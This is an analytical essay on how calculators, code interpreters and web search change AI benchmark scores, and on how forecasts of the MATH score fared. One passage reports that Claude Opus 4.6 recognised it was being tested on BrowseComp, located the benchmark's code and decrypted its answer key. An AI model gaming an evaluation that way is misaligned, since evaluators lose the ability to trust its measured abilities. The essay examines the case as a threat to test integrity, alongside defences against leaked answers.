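| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |
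| AIME 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.8 | 100 | 7.2 | 100% |
| ArXivMath, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 2.6 | 29% |

The scores for Opus 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, and those for Opus 4.5 come from its own system card. The scores for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 come from CodingFleet, a review site that copied them from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5. The Mythos Preview scores come from a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

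On Humanity's Last Exam, tools consistently added between 4 and 11 points. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos Preview, the model with tools could search the web, open pages and run code. The total scores don't show how much each of these contributed, so the gains don't measure arithmetic. The exam covers dozens of subjects, and facts from the web may well account for much of the gain.

Small differences between these gains mean little. In CodingFleet's copy of the earlier table, Fable 5 rises from 56.8% to 64.5%, a gain of 7.7 points, but the later system card puts its gain at 6.0. Token budgets also differ between rows, since Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at one million tokens in both conditions, while Mythos Preview could use up to three million with tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores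 on its text-only questions.

The AIME result tests the effect of code more cleanly, since Python was the only tool. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92.8% over five runs without it and 100% with it, a gain of about two of the 30 problems. Anthropic suspects the model may have seen some of the material in training, which would inflate the score without tools and make the gain look smaller.

ArXivMath takes its problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 attempted 49 problems four times in each condition, and its scores correspond to 179 and 184 right answers out of 196. A single problem that went from wrong in all four runs to right in all four would account for four of the five extra right answers, so the result is compatible with no effect.

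### FrontierMath and CritPt

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, has no good published pair of scores with and without tools. Epoch AI's set-up always includes Python, so it produces no score without tools. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an earlier round in which models attempted 48 of the hardest problems with code and web search. Epoch AI considered search acceptable partly because the problems aren't public. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

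OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the corrected version of that test, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. OpenAI gives only one score, so readers can't tell how much the result depended on tools. The table also shows each model's best result at any effort setting. If a developer picked the best setting separately for runs with and without tools, the difference between the two scores would reflect both tools and effort.

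Comparisons between different people's tests are even less reliable. OpenAI said that o3-mini, a model from early 2025, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when told to use Python. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports weaker results from the ordinary chat version and suggests that OpenAI's use of tools may be part of the reason. But OpenAI also seems to have given the model more time and, in some experiments, more attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI didn't use Epoch AI's method in those tests.

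CritPt consists of research problems in theoretical physics. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed early promise on narrow parts of the problems, particularly with coding tools, but could solve very few full problems. Code removes calculation mistakes, but a full research problem also requires a long chain of correct decisions about what to calculate.

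Later CritPt results come from runs with tools. Anthropic's 2026 scores, for example, are averages over 16 such runs at each problem, after experts had corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements. Artificial Analysis allows tools on CritPt but forbids them on its 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, so a difference between a model's scores on the two tests could come from the subjects, the tool access or both. The 2025 results are also out of date. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) finds that the leading physics benchmarks are close to saturation once experts regrade the answers.

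### Why gains shrink as models improve

In the formula, a perfect calculator adds

gain = P(right set-up) × (1 − pᵏ)

The second factor is the share of correctly set-up problems that arithmetic errors make wrong, and it falls quickly as arithmetic improves. The table uses the invented elementary problems again, with a set-up probability of 0.90 and eight operations.

| Accuracy per operation | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
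|---|---|---|---|
| Score without a calculator | 60% | 83% | 89% |
| Gain from a perfect calculator (points) | 30 | 7 | 0.7 |

When a model scores 89% without a calculator, nearly all of its mistakes are in setting up the problem, which a calculator can't fix.

High scores also limit how much a tool can add, since a model that already scores 93% can gain at most 7 points. This is why Opus 4.5 gained so little on AIME even though Python removed all its remaining errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 had the lowest score without tools and gained the most, while Fable 5.1 had the highest and gained the least, partly because of the same limit. The share of errors removed varies less, from 10% to 18%, and shows no steady trend across seven models. Fable 5.1 has the lowest share, perhaps because it had already learned more of what the others had to look up.

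A small gain therefore doesn't show that tools are useless to a model, because the test may have few questions left on which they could help. Measuring how much a calculator helps a strong model requires problems with many operations or long numbers, such as the many-digit multiplications that models still get wrong.

### How models misuse tools

The simplest failure is not using the tool. One of Davis and Aaronson's problems involved compound interest, an obvious case for a calculator, but GPT-4 analysed it wrongly and never called Code Interpreter. They also found that GPT-4 often did calculations itself that Wolfram Alpha would have done more reliably.

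Sending the tool the wrong expression is more common. GPT-4 scored zero on 22 of the 32 numerical problems with Code Interpreter, and Davis and Aaronson marked only one of these as a possible miscalculation. A better calculator wouldn't have helped with 15 of them. Davis and Aaronson attributed 11 of those to a wrong analysis or a misunderstood problem and four to a wrong formula, such as a non-relativistic one where the problem needed relativity.

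A model can also choose a method that doesn't suit the tool. To estimate one very small probability, GPT-4 wrote a program that ran random trials and counted how often the event occurred. If an event happens once in ten billion trials, a million trials will almost certainly give an estimate of zero, which is useless even though the program runs correctly.

The model then has to interpret the tool's output. On the seven problems that required sorting objects or events, GPT-4 always queried Wolfram Alpha for the quantities, and on two of them it used badly wrong values that Wolfram Alpha returned. It sometimes identified results that made no physical sense, but it could rarely find the cause or recover.

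Unit mistakes are easy to miss because the program reports no error. Python's sine function takes an angle in radians, so sin(30) returns about −0.99 instead of the 0.5 that a student working in degrees would expect. On one of Davis and Aaronson's gravity problems, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha solved most of the problem but couldn't convert the units, and received three-quarters of the credit.

Rounding in the last step can make an answer wrong. Python's rounding function turns 2.5 into 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while most people would write 3. A scoring rule that requires an exact match will mark the 2 wrong.

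A test that checks only final answers can miss some effects of a tool. For example, a model with a code interpreter may find the right number by checking thousands of cases with a program, and get full marks without giving an argument for why the answer is correct.

### The ORCA test of everyday calculations

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations in areas such as finance, health, physics and statistics. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators. The team used the company's calculators to produce the correct answers, and recommends that language models leave numerical work to dedicated calculation software. The company has an interest in the result, so the method is worth examining closely.

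| Model | All 500 tasks (%) | Mathematics and conversions (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0 | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4 | 62.8 | 76.9 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0 | 74.1 | 31.3 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 59.9 | 26.6 |

The researchers attribute 34.7% of the mistakes to precision or rounding, 33.4% to calculation, 13.4% to wrong methods and 11.8% to wrong assumptions. In one calculation error, ChatGPT-5 gave the odds of matching five of six lottery numbers drawn from 76 as 1 in 401,397. The right answer is 1 in 520,521, which a calculator would give from the correct formula.

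These scores may reflect some tool use, however. The researchers used each developer's own interface, in some cases the free version, and don't report whether any model could run code or did. Their descriptions of the models mention Gemini's built-in programming abilities and Claude's use of tools. ORCA therefore measures what a user of those products might have got in October 2025 and can't show how much a calculator would add.

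The five models averaged 54.5%. Based on the error shares, a perfect calculator could raise that average to at most about 85%, if it removed every calculation and rounding mistake and all those answers then came out right. Removing only the calculation mistakes would raise it to about 70%.

Even these limits may be too generous, because some of the labels look doubtful. One question asks how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 saved will have at 67 if they add $500 a month and earn 7% a year. Omni's answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok's is $1,056,211.38. The researchers say that Grok miscalculated the growth of the original $40,000, but that error is only $48, while the two answers differ by more than $46,000. The difference comes from the timing of the deposits, which the question doesn't specify. Omni's figure counts the $500 a month as $6,000 paid at the end of each year. If the $6,000 is paid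 at the start of each year instead, the total matches Grok's answer to the cent.

Other questions also depend on Omni's conventions. In one, the expected answer for a puppy's adult weight is its current weight divided by its age in weeks, multiplied by 52. DeepSeek used a different rule of thumb and scored zero. In another, ChatGPT-5 replied that the stress concentration in a metal composite couldn't be calculated from the information given. Stress concentration depends on the shape of the part, which the question doesn't describe, but the researchers counted the reply as a refusal.

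The strict marking also lowers the scores. Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but reported it as 31.8 instead of 31.9, which counted as a complete failure. An error that small would hardly matter to someone who wants a rough idea of their health, though a similar one might matter a great deal to an accountant.

All five models scored at least 32 points lower on physics than on mathematics and conversions, a gap of more than five standard errors. The scores don't show whether physics questions needed more operations or were harder to set up. Running the same 500 questions with written working alone, and then with a calculator, would help separate these two explanations.

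## Deciding whether a score obtained with tools should count

How many integers n from 1 to 1,000 make n² + 3n + 5 divisible by 121? One way to find out is to complete the square:

4(n² + 3n + 5) = (2n + 3)² + 11

If 121 divided the left side, 11 would divide (2n + 3)², and therefore 2n + 3 itself, because 11 is prime. But then 121 would divide (2n + 3)², and the right side would leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 121. No integer works, so the answer is 0.

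A program can get the same answer by trying every n:

`sum((n*n + 3*n + 5) % 121 == 0 for n in range(1, 1001))`

Writing that line requires understanding the question but no number theory. The question tests whether a model without tools can find an argument, and whether a model with a code interpreter can turn a sentence into a loop. Whether a score with tools should count therefore depends on which ability the reader wants to know about.

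### The argument over calculators in 2023

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, reviewed how well forecasters had predicted scores on MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests. The best score by his deadline was 69.6%. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had since reached 84.3%. Someone objected in another comment that this score wouldn't count, because many contests disqualify anyone who uses a calculator or a script. Steinhardt replied, in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, by asking whether that was clear, since he saw nothing in the forecasting question that ruled the score out.

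Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of both tests, defended the restriction in a comment included in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. The people who wrote the problems assumed that nobody would have a calculator, and his team collected human scores for comparison under the same rule. He argued that someone with a powerful calculator could try a thousand options on many AIME problems, and the test would then provide almost no information about problem-solving. He thought calculators were fine on MMLU because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

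One commenter opposed the rule against calculators, arguing that they should count given the benchmark's ultimate purpose, and that banning AI models from using symbolic logic can't serve as a safety strategy. Another argued that the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a transformer could in theory contain a calculator. A defender of the rule replied that "no calculators" exams ban particular tools but still allow mental arithmetic, and that the same distinction works for transformers.

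Part of the trouble was where the rule appeared. Hendrycks traced it to an early 2022 comment on a question at Metaculus, a forecasting site. Barnett had opened that question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), in December 2021. Steinhardt's own question may never have included the rule. Another forecast, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoids the problem by including "using a no-calculator rule" in its title.

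### How well the arguments hold up

Hendrycks is right about problems like the one above. Contest writers can choose numbers that make it too slow to try every case by hand, so contestants have to look for a mathematical argument. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can often test every candidate.

A rough calculation shows how much information can be lost this way. Suppose a model solves a problem by hand with probability h, and when it fails, a script finds the answer with probability s. Its score with code is then h + (1 − h)s. The table compares two invented models on 30 problems, with s = 0.9 for both.

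| Condition | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20% | 80% | 60 | 5.8 |
| With code | 92% | 98% | 6 | 1.1 |

The test easily separates the two models when they work by hand. If they can use code and a script can help with every problem, the gap between their scores could be luck. If a script could help with only a third of the problems, the gap would still be 42 points. The claim that allowing code removes "nearly all" the information is therefore fair for a test made up of counting problems, but probably too strong for one with a lot of geometry.

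Banning code doesn't guarantee that the test measures insight, however. One problem from the 2025 AIME rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the original and rotated curves cross in the fourth quadrant. According to Epoch AI, a clever contestant would notice that the rotation has the same effect as a reflection, which reduces the problem to x² + √3x − 4 = 0. All the leading models of the time solved the problem reliably without the reflection, by working out the equation of the rotated curve and solving a fourth-degree equation.

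The divisibility question can be solved in a similar way. A model can check the 11 possible remainders when n is divided by 11 and find that only a remainder of 4 makes the expression divisible by 11. Substituting n = 11k + 4 gives 121(k² + k) + 33, which always leaves a remainder of 33 when divided by 121. This takes some number theory, but it is closer to a search than to the short argument above. A model with a large token budget can do long calculations that contestants rarely have time for. Its score without tools therefore reflects both reliable calculation and insight, in a different mixture from a person's score on the same problems.

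The argument from the human scores is sound, but it applies only to comparisons between models and people. If people took a test without calculators, a model with one can't fairly be compared with them. When the only question is which of two models is more useful, the argument gives no reason to test them without calculators.

The exception for MMLU is too broad. A calculator has little effect on what a test of medicine measures, because arithmetic is incidental there. But one of MMLU's elementary mathematics examples is to compute 107 × 25, and with a calculator that question measures little more than the ability to copy numbers. A rule for each subject would make more sense than one for the whole test. This matters for any claim that a model is better at medicine than at elementary mathematics, because a calculator changes the meaning of the mathematics score much more than that of the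 medicine score.

People deciding whether to use a system, or worrying about what it could do, need to know the abilities of the whole system, tools included. A developer can't make a model safe by assuming that nobody will ever connect it to a calculator. This is a reason to run a second test with tools, but the test without them remains just as informative about the network.

### A calculator inside the network

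The suggestion that a network could contain its own calculator was hypothetical in 2023. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes work at the company Percepta that puts something more powerful than a calculator inside a transformer. According to *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com about checking the company's claims, Percepta compiles a program interpreter into the model's weights, so the model can run programs as it generates tokens, without an outside tool.

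Such a model has to look up values that it wrote earlier, and Percepta does this by placing memory addresses on a parabola. For example, let address j have the key (2j, −j²), and let a request for address i be (i, 1). Attention scores each key by multiplying matching entries and adding:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

This is largest when j = i, so attention selects exactly the requested address. The geometry also makes the search fast. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, while in Percepta's design the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of earlier tokens. After a million tokens, that is roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million.

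A network that only does addition can be tiny. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* was prompted by reports that the coding agents Claude and Codex had built one with fewer than 1,000 parameters, and its author guessed that 100 would be enough. GPT-3 was far larger but still made mistakes on three-digit sums, evidently because of its training rather than its size.

A transformer can contain a calculator, but a model is still distinct from its tools. A built-in adder would be part of the network and present in every test, like a person's mental arithmetic. However, a model that could run a thousand-step loop internally would solve the divisibility question without tools by trying every case, without constructing an argument. If a network can do this quickly, banning tools no longer makes the model reason.

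### Epoch AI's criticism of Grok 4's scores

When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it reported that the model scored higher with Python than without it on the AIME and the HMMT, another high-school competition. Epoch AI advised readers to disregard the scores obtained with Python. Its reason, much the same as Hendrycks's, was that the problems are meant to be solved by hand and were never intended to stay difficult for someone who can write code.

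One example is the AIME problem about sums of three cubes, which a short script solves easily. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on it 100 times without code, the model answered correctly twice.

The criticism doesn't change the verdict on Grok 4 much. Without Python, the model scored 88% on a combination of the AIME, the HMMT and a practice version of the AIME, three points above the previous best. On the AIME and the HMMT, xAI's figures were statistically indistinguishable from those of MathArena, an independent tester. Epoch AI called some of xAI's charts misleading but said this did not undermine its overall conclusion.

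The advice to "disregard" Grok 4's score with Python makes sense when comparing the model with contestants, or with models that couldn't run code. It goes too far as a general rule, because a score with Python measures how well the model writes short mathematical programs. Contest problems measure this poorly, though, since most of the programs they require are easy to write.

### What testers do in 2026

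Testers in 2026 have no common rule. Anthropic often publishes scores both with and without tools, while Epoch AI always allows Python on FrontierMath.

Artificial Analysis runs each test in its index under one fixed set of conditions. It publishes a table showing whether tools are allowed, how many times each question is repeated, how answers are scored and whether the questions are private. The table helps readers spot tests where a model could look up the answers. Five of the nine tests are private, so a model is unlikely to find their answers online. Two of the four public tests don't allow tools. The other two, which both involve work at a computer's command line, do. The table omits token budgets and search filters, so it isn't a complete record of the conditions.

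The argument about calculators matters less for new scores as evaluators stop using contest problems such as the AIME, but it still matters to anyone comparing new models with old ones.

### How web search can find the answers

Search creates a different problem from code. A script still has to work out the answer, while a search may simply find it.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the lowest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the middle level, the model finds material about the question that narrows down the possibilities. At the highest level, it finds a page with both the question and its answer, and only has to copy the answer. For the divisibility question, examples of the three levels might be a link to a file named after the test, a forum post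 that suggests completing the square, and a page that gives the answer as 0.

A model can find a test's answers online without looking for them. Epoch AI could use Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents in parallel, only through xAI's website, where it tended to search the web even for simple word problems. It often found write-ups of the problems Epoch AI wanted it to solve.

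Encrypting a benchmark's answers does not always stop a model from reading them. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's account of a test of the model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. In 11 cases, the model's answer came from material about the benchmark. Most of these answers had leaked through sources such as papers and blog posts that quoted them. But in two runs the model inferred that it might be taking a test, worked out which one, found the benchmark's code online and decrypted the answer key.

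OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the case as a threat to the integrity of testing. The effect on the score was small, since 11 of 1,266 questions is less than 0.9%. The method is more worrying, because any model that can search and run code could try it, and stronger models will probably succeed more often.

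Evaluators have several defences, each with a weakness:

- **Private questions** are the safest, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.
- **New questions** have no published answers at first, but the protection wears off.
- **Blocking websites** stops known leaks, but it misses copies on other sites and may also block useful sources.
- **Reading transcripts**, usually with another model, catches leaks that the filter missed, but only after the run, and the reader may overlook some.

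The evaluator then has to decide how to score the answers it finds came from leaked pages. Suppose a model gets 640 of 1,000 questions right, and 30 of those answers came from leaked pages. Counting them as correct gives 64.0%. Marking them wrong, as Anthropic does, gives 61.0%, which is probably a little harsh because the model might have solved some of them anyway. Dropping the 30 questions gives 610 out of 970, or 62.9%. The choice matters less than publishing the number of leaked answers, which lets readers calculate all three scores.

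A filter that blocks leaked answers should still let the model search the ordinary literature. The mathematicians who tried Grok 4 for Epoch AI considered literature search one of its main strengths. On a problem from her own research, Greta Panova saw it find obscure formulas that even experts might not know, then make a mistake in the final calculation. Finding and applying a formula is useful work, but finding the answer key is not evidence of how the model would do on a question that nobody has answered.

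### Choosing a condition for each purpose

| Purpose | Condition | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models with people under exam rules | Written working and whatever aids the exam allows, with no search and one attempt | The exam's rules, the token budget, the prompt and who marked the answers |
| Studying what a network has learned | No tools, with direct answers and written working tested separately | Whether reasoning was off, the prompt, the token limit and how the tester ruled out hidden tool use |
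| Estimating what a deployed system can do | The tools, settings and limits that users get | The product and version, the tools, time and cost per task, attempts and search filters |
| Assessing danger | The best tools and help that a capable attacker could get, with many attempts | Success per attempt and over all attempts, the total budget, the safeguards in place, search filters and leaks found |

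A model that is being compared with people should be tested under similar conditions. Human candidates can usually write on paper, so GPT-3's direct answers on MMLU can't be compared well with a student's. If an exam allows a calculator, the model should get one too, but not a code interpreter, which can do far more. It should also submit one answer per question. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions, compare them in pairs and submit the winner. In MathArena's earlier work on proofs, this procedure had almost doubled models' scores. Markers should ideally be independent and not know which model wrote which solution. xAI marked Grok 4 Heavy's answers to another olympiad itself, so its reported score of 62% is hard to compare with other results.

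Even a calculator hides what the network itself has learned, so a tester who wants to measure that needs to be sure that no tool is running unseen. This is easier with a model on the tester's own computer than with a chatbot on a website. The prompt also affects the score. Many of Grok 4's first answers on the olympiad gave a result with hardly any explanation. A prompt from its training raised its score from 12% to 21%, so the lower score understated what the network had learned about writing proofs.

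A test of a deployed system should use the product that people will use, because different versions of the same model can behave differently. One school word problem asks how many trucks it takes to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each if a truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The total weight is exactly three truckloads, but each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so the answer is four. Grok 4 got this right ten times out of ten through xAI's API but only about half the time in the web app. The API score would have misled a customer who planned to use the app. Testers should also filter out leaked answers, because a customer's own questions won't have an answer key online.

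**Danger.** A low score is reassuring only if the model had every advantage that an attacker could give it. An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Grok 4 solved the problem about cubes in 2% of its attempts. At that rate, it would have a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The chance of at least one success is the right measure when an attacker can easily recognise a success, as with a program meant to break into a computer. Extra attempts help much less when success is hard to check, as with a recipe that may not work.

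Tests for dangerous capabilities should let the model use the open literature, because an attacker could read it too. They should still discount answers taken from the benchmark's answer key, because counting them would exaggerate what the model can do. But if a model recognises that it is being tested and decrypts the key, the evaluator should report this separately, because it may be better evidence of a dangerous ability than the answers would have been.

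## Forecasting a test score when tools may be used

Forecasting a test score requires predicting how good the models will be, which tools people will try, and whether results obtained with those tools will count under the rules. The best-documented example is MATH, the set of contest problems at issue in the 2023 argument over calculators.

### Why the 2021 forecasts failed

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the highest score any model would reach on MATH. The record at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google reported a score of 50.3% from its model Minerva. Another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, had put the chance of a score that high by 2026 at about one in four.

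*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained on another 26 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. The researchers kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost. Minerva wrote out its steps but used no tools.

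| Model | Score on MATH (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with further training (the old record) | 6.9 | – |
| PaLM | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Minerva, majority vote of 64 answers | 50.3 | 16.7 |

Nearly all of the rise came from the extra training and from majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 30% of a model's solutions to a problem reach the right answer, and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the model submits the right answer.

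Extrapolation failed partly because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The published record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and existing models could already do much better. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, it scored 19.1%.

A record also changes only when someone publishes a better score. The day before Google announced Minerva, the highest published score was still 6.9%. If the forecast had been checked that day, its prediction of 12.7% would have been too high.

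### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt published his own forecast in July 2022, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group spent an hour on it and approached the question in several ways:

- **The past rate of progress.** The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% in a year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which gives 71%.
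- **Known ways to improve.** He thought a better method than majority voting could easily add 8 points, more mathematical training about 5, a better-trained base model about 4 and better written working 3 to 5. If a large organisation tried, his median for the total gain was 21 points, which also gives 71%.
- **The chance of no progress.** Major language-model papers had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. The same calculation for large papers on mathematics gave 33%. Allowing for the link between the two, he put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.
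- **The remaining errors.** His group estimated that about 30% of Minerva's errors were mistakes in calculation. Minerva got 49.7% of the problems wrong, so these mistakes cost it about 15 points.

His first median was 71%, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. He gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

### Why a calculator recovers less than the share of errors

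Minerva would gain 15 points if a calculator corrected every answer with a calculation mistake. Steinhardt knew that the real gain might be much smaller, because a calculator had raised PaLM's score by only 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Wei and colleagues measured even smaller gains on the same test.

| Model | Written working (%) | With a calculator (%) | Share of errors removed |
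|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 14.3 | 17.8 | 4% |
| GPT-3 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 5% |
| PaLM | 56.9 | 58.6 | 4% |
| Codex | 63.1 | 65.4 | 6% |

If a calculator removed the same share of Minerva's errors on MATH, the score would rise by only two or three points. Even Steinhardt's figure for PaLM implies a gain of about four points.

The two figures for PaLM may differ because of the prompts or the way each team added the calculator. Published scores don't always make clear whether the model used a calculator. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, the 2022 announcement of the model, gives its GSM8K score as 58% and compares it with an earlier record of 55%, set with a calculator. It doesn't mention whether PaLM had one, though 58% is close to the score Wei and colleagues got with a calculator.

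There are several reasons why the share of errors overstates the gain:

- A solution can contain more than one mistake. Correcting the arithmetic doesn't help if the model also chose the wrong formula.
- Many calculations on MATH are algebra. A model that expands (x − 3)² as x² − 9 has made a calculation mistake, but an ordinary calculator can't correct it.
- The tool can introduce errors. The program Wei and colleagues used copied each recalculated result into later equations by matching text. On another set of word problems, ASDiv, this lowered PaLM's score from 73.9% to 72.6%.
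- Other improvements may fix the same mistakes first. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that a medium-sized Minerva solved and a small one did not. The small model had made calculation mistakes on 70 of them, and the medium-sized one solved all 70 without a tool.

A calculator can still help a weak model a great deal on easy problems. On MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, a calculator raised the score of UL2, a small Google model, from 19.1% to 42.7%. UL2 evidently set up many of these problems correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

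A forecaster also has to account for the chance that nobody tries the tool. Steinhardt estimated about a 50% chance that a calculator would be used if an industry laboratory published at least one paper focused on mathematics that year. He put the chance of a large mathematics paper at about 67%, so the overall chance of a calculator was about one in three. An expected gain of 15 points from using one would therefore add 5 points to the forecast, and an expected gain of 4 points would add 1.3.

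He evidently assumed that a score with a calculator would count. The question let models use "scratch space" before answering and banned training on the test problems, but it had no rule about tools.

In November 2022, *PAL*, the paper on program-aided language models, reported running code to solve school word problems. The method depended on writing the program in steps. When the model wrote a single-line expression instead, its score fell to the level it reached by answering directly.

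### The result, and the Code Interpreter score

By 30 June 2023 the record on MATH had reached 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The model used majority voting but no code. Steinhardt reviewed his forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) and found that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance of a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4% from GPT-4, fell at the 66th percentile.

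The rules affected this result even without a calculator. The same OpenAI paper included a better way of choosing among answers, which raised the score by about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded the higher score because the method used training data the question didn't allow. Counting it would have made the result nearly 80%, above his median instead of below it.

A few weeks later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported 84.3% in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. This result came too late to count for Steinhardt's question, and a no-calculator rule would have excluded it anyway. The paper also shows how the score built up.

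| Condition | Score on MATH (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2 | – |
| GPT-4 with written working | 50.4 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7 | 19.3 |
| The same, told to check its answer with code | 73.5 | 3.9 |
| The same, with a weighted vote of 16 answers | 84.3 | 10.8 |

With a single attempt and no instruction to check its work, Code Interpreter only matched the existing record. Checking and voting produced its entire 14.7-point lead over that record. Code may still have helped, because the record-holder had extra mathematical training that Code Interpreter may have lacked.

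Comparing GPT-4 to Code Interpreter is a fairer test of how much running code helps, but the two may be different versions of the model, so part of the 19.3-point gain may have nothing to do with code. A more controlled comparison uses Code Interpreter alone. Letting it run code once per problem raised its score by 6.9 points over banning code, and letting it run code freely raised the score further.

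The gain from checking also depended on code. When the researchers told the model to check its answer in words, its score fell slightly, to 69.3%. Code therefore accounted for between 11 and 23 of the 34 points that separate 84.3% from GPT-4's score with written working. Voting added another 11 points. Code contributed to that gain too, because the vote gave more weight to answers that had passed the model's own check, and about 96% of those answers were right.

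Steinhardt's estimate for a calculator would have been a poor guide to a code interpreter. Code Interpreter made 39% fewer errors than GPT-4 with written working, which is more than the 30% share his group had attributed to calculation. About 42% of its solutions used SymPy, a Python library that does algebra. The model could also run a program, check the result and try another approach if the result made no sense. On a problem about waiting for a bus, it got −311 minutes, then 331 twice, then changed its method and got the right answer of 18.

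Code Interpreter's advantage over GPT-4 varied by subject, as one would expect if programs can replace some kinds of reasoning better than others. It made 55% fewer errors in number theory, where a program can often try every case, but only 27% fewer in geometry.

### Which forecasters did best

The table compares the median forecasts from July 2022 with the results a year later.

| Forecaster | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
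|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73 | 82 |
| Metaculus | 74 | Similar to Steinhardt |
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

All three did reasonably well on MATH, but Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was much too low. Steinhardt had pointed this out at the time by combining the scores of two existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva scored 20.1 points higher on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would give 67.5 + 20.1 × 19/57, or 74.2%, which was higher than Hypermind's median for the following year.

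In a separate forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong track records) predicted scores for 2024 and 2030. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but in the first round they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, even though Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were forecasting.

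Steinhardt ranked Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind. This is weak evidence about who forecasts best in general, because it rests on two benchmarks and Steinhardt was ranking himself. The tournament had no question about 2023, so he judged its forecasts against what Metaculus expected for 2024, which favours anyone who agreed with Metaculus.

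### A bet with a no-calculator rule

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who had opened the Metaculus question on MATH, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu made a public bet in response to a claim that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, and the two bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version that ran until 2030, at odds of three to one in their favour.

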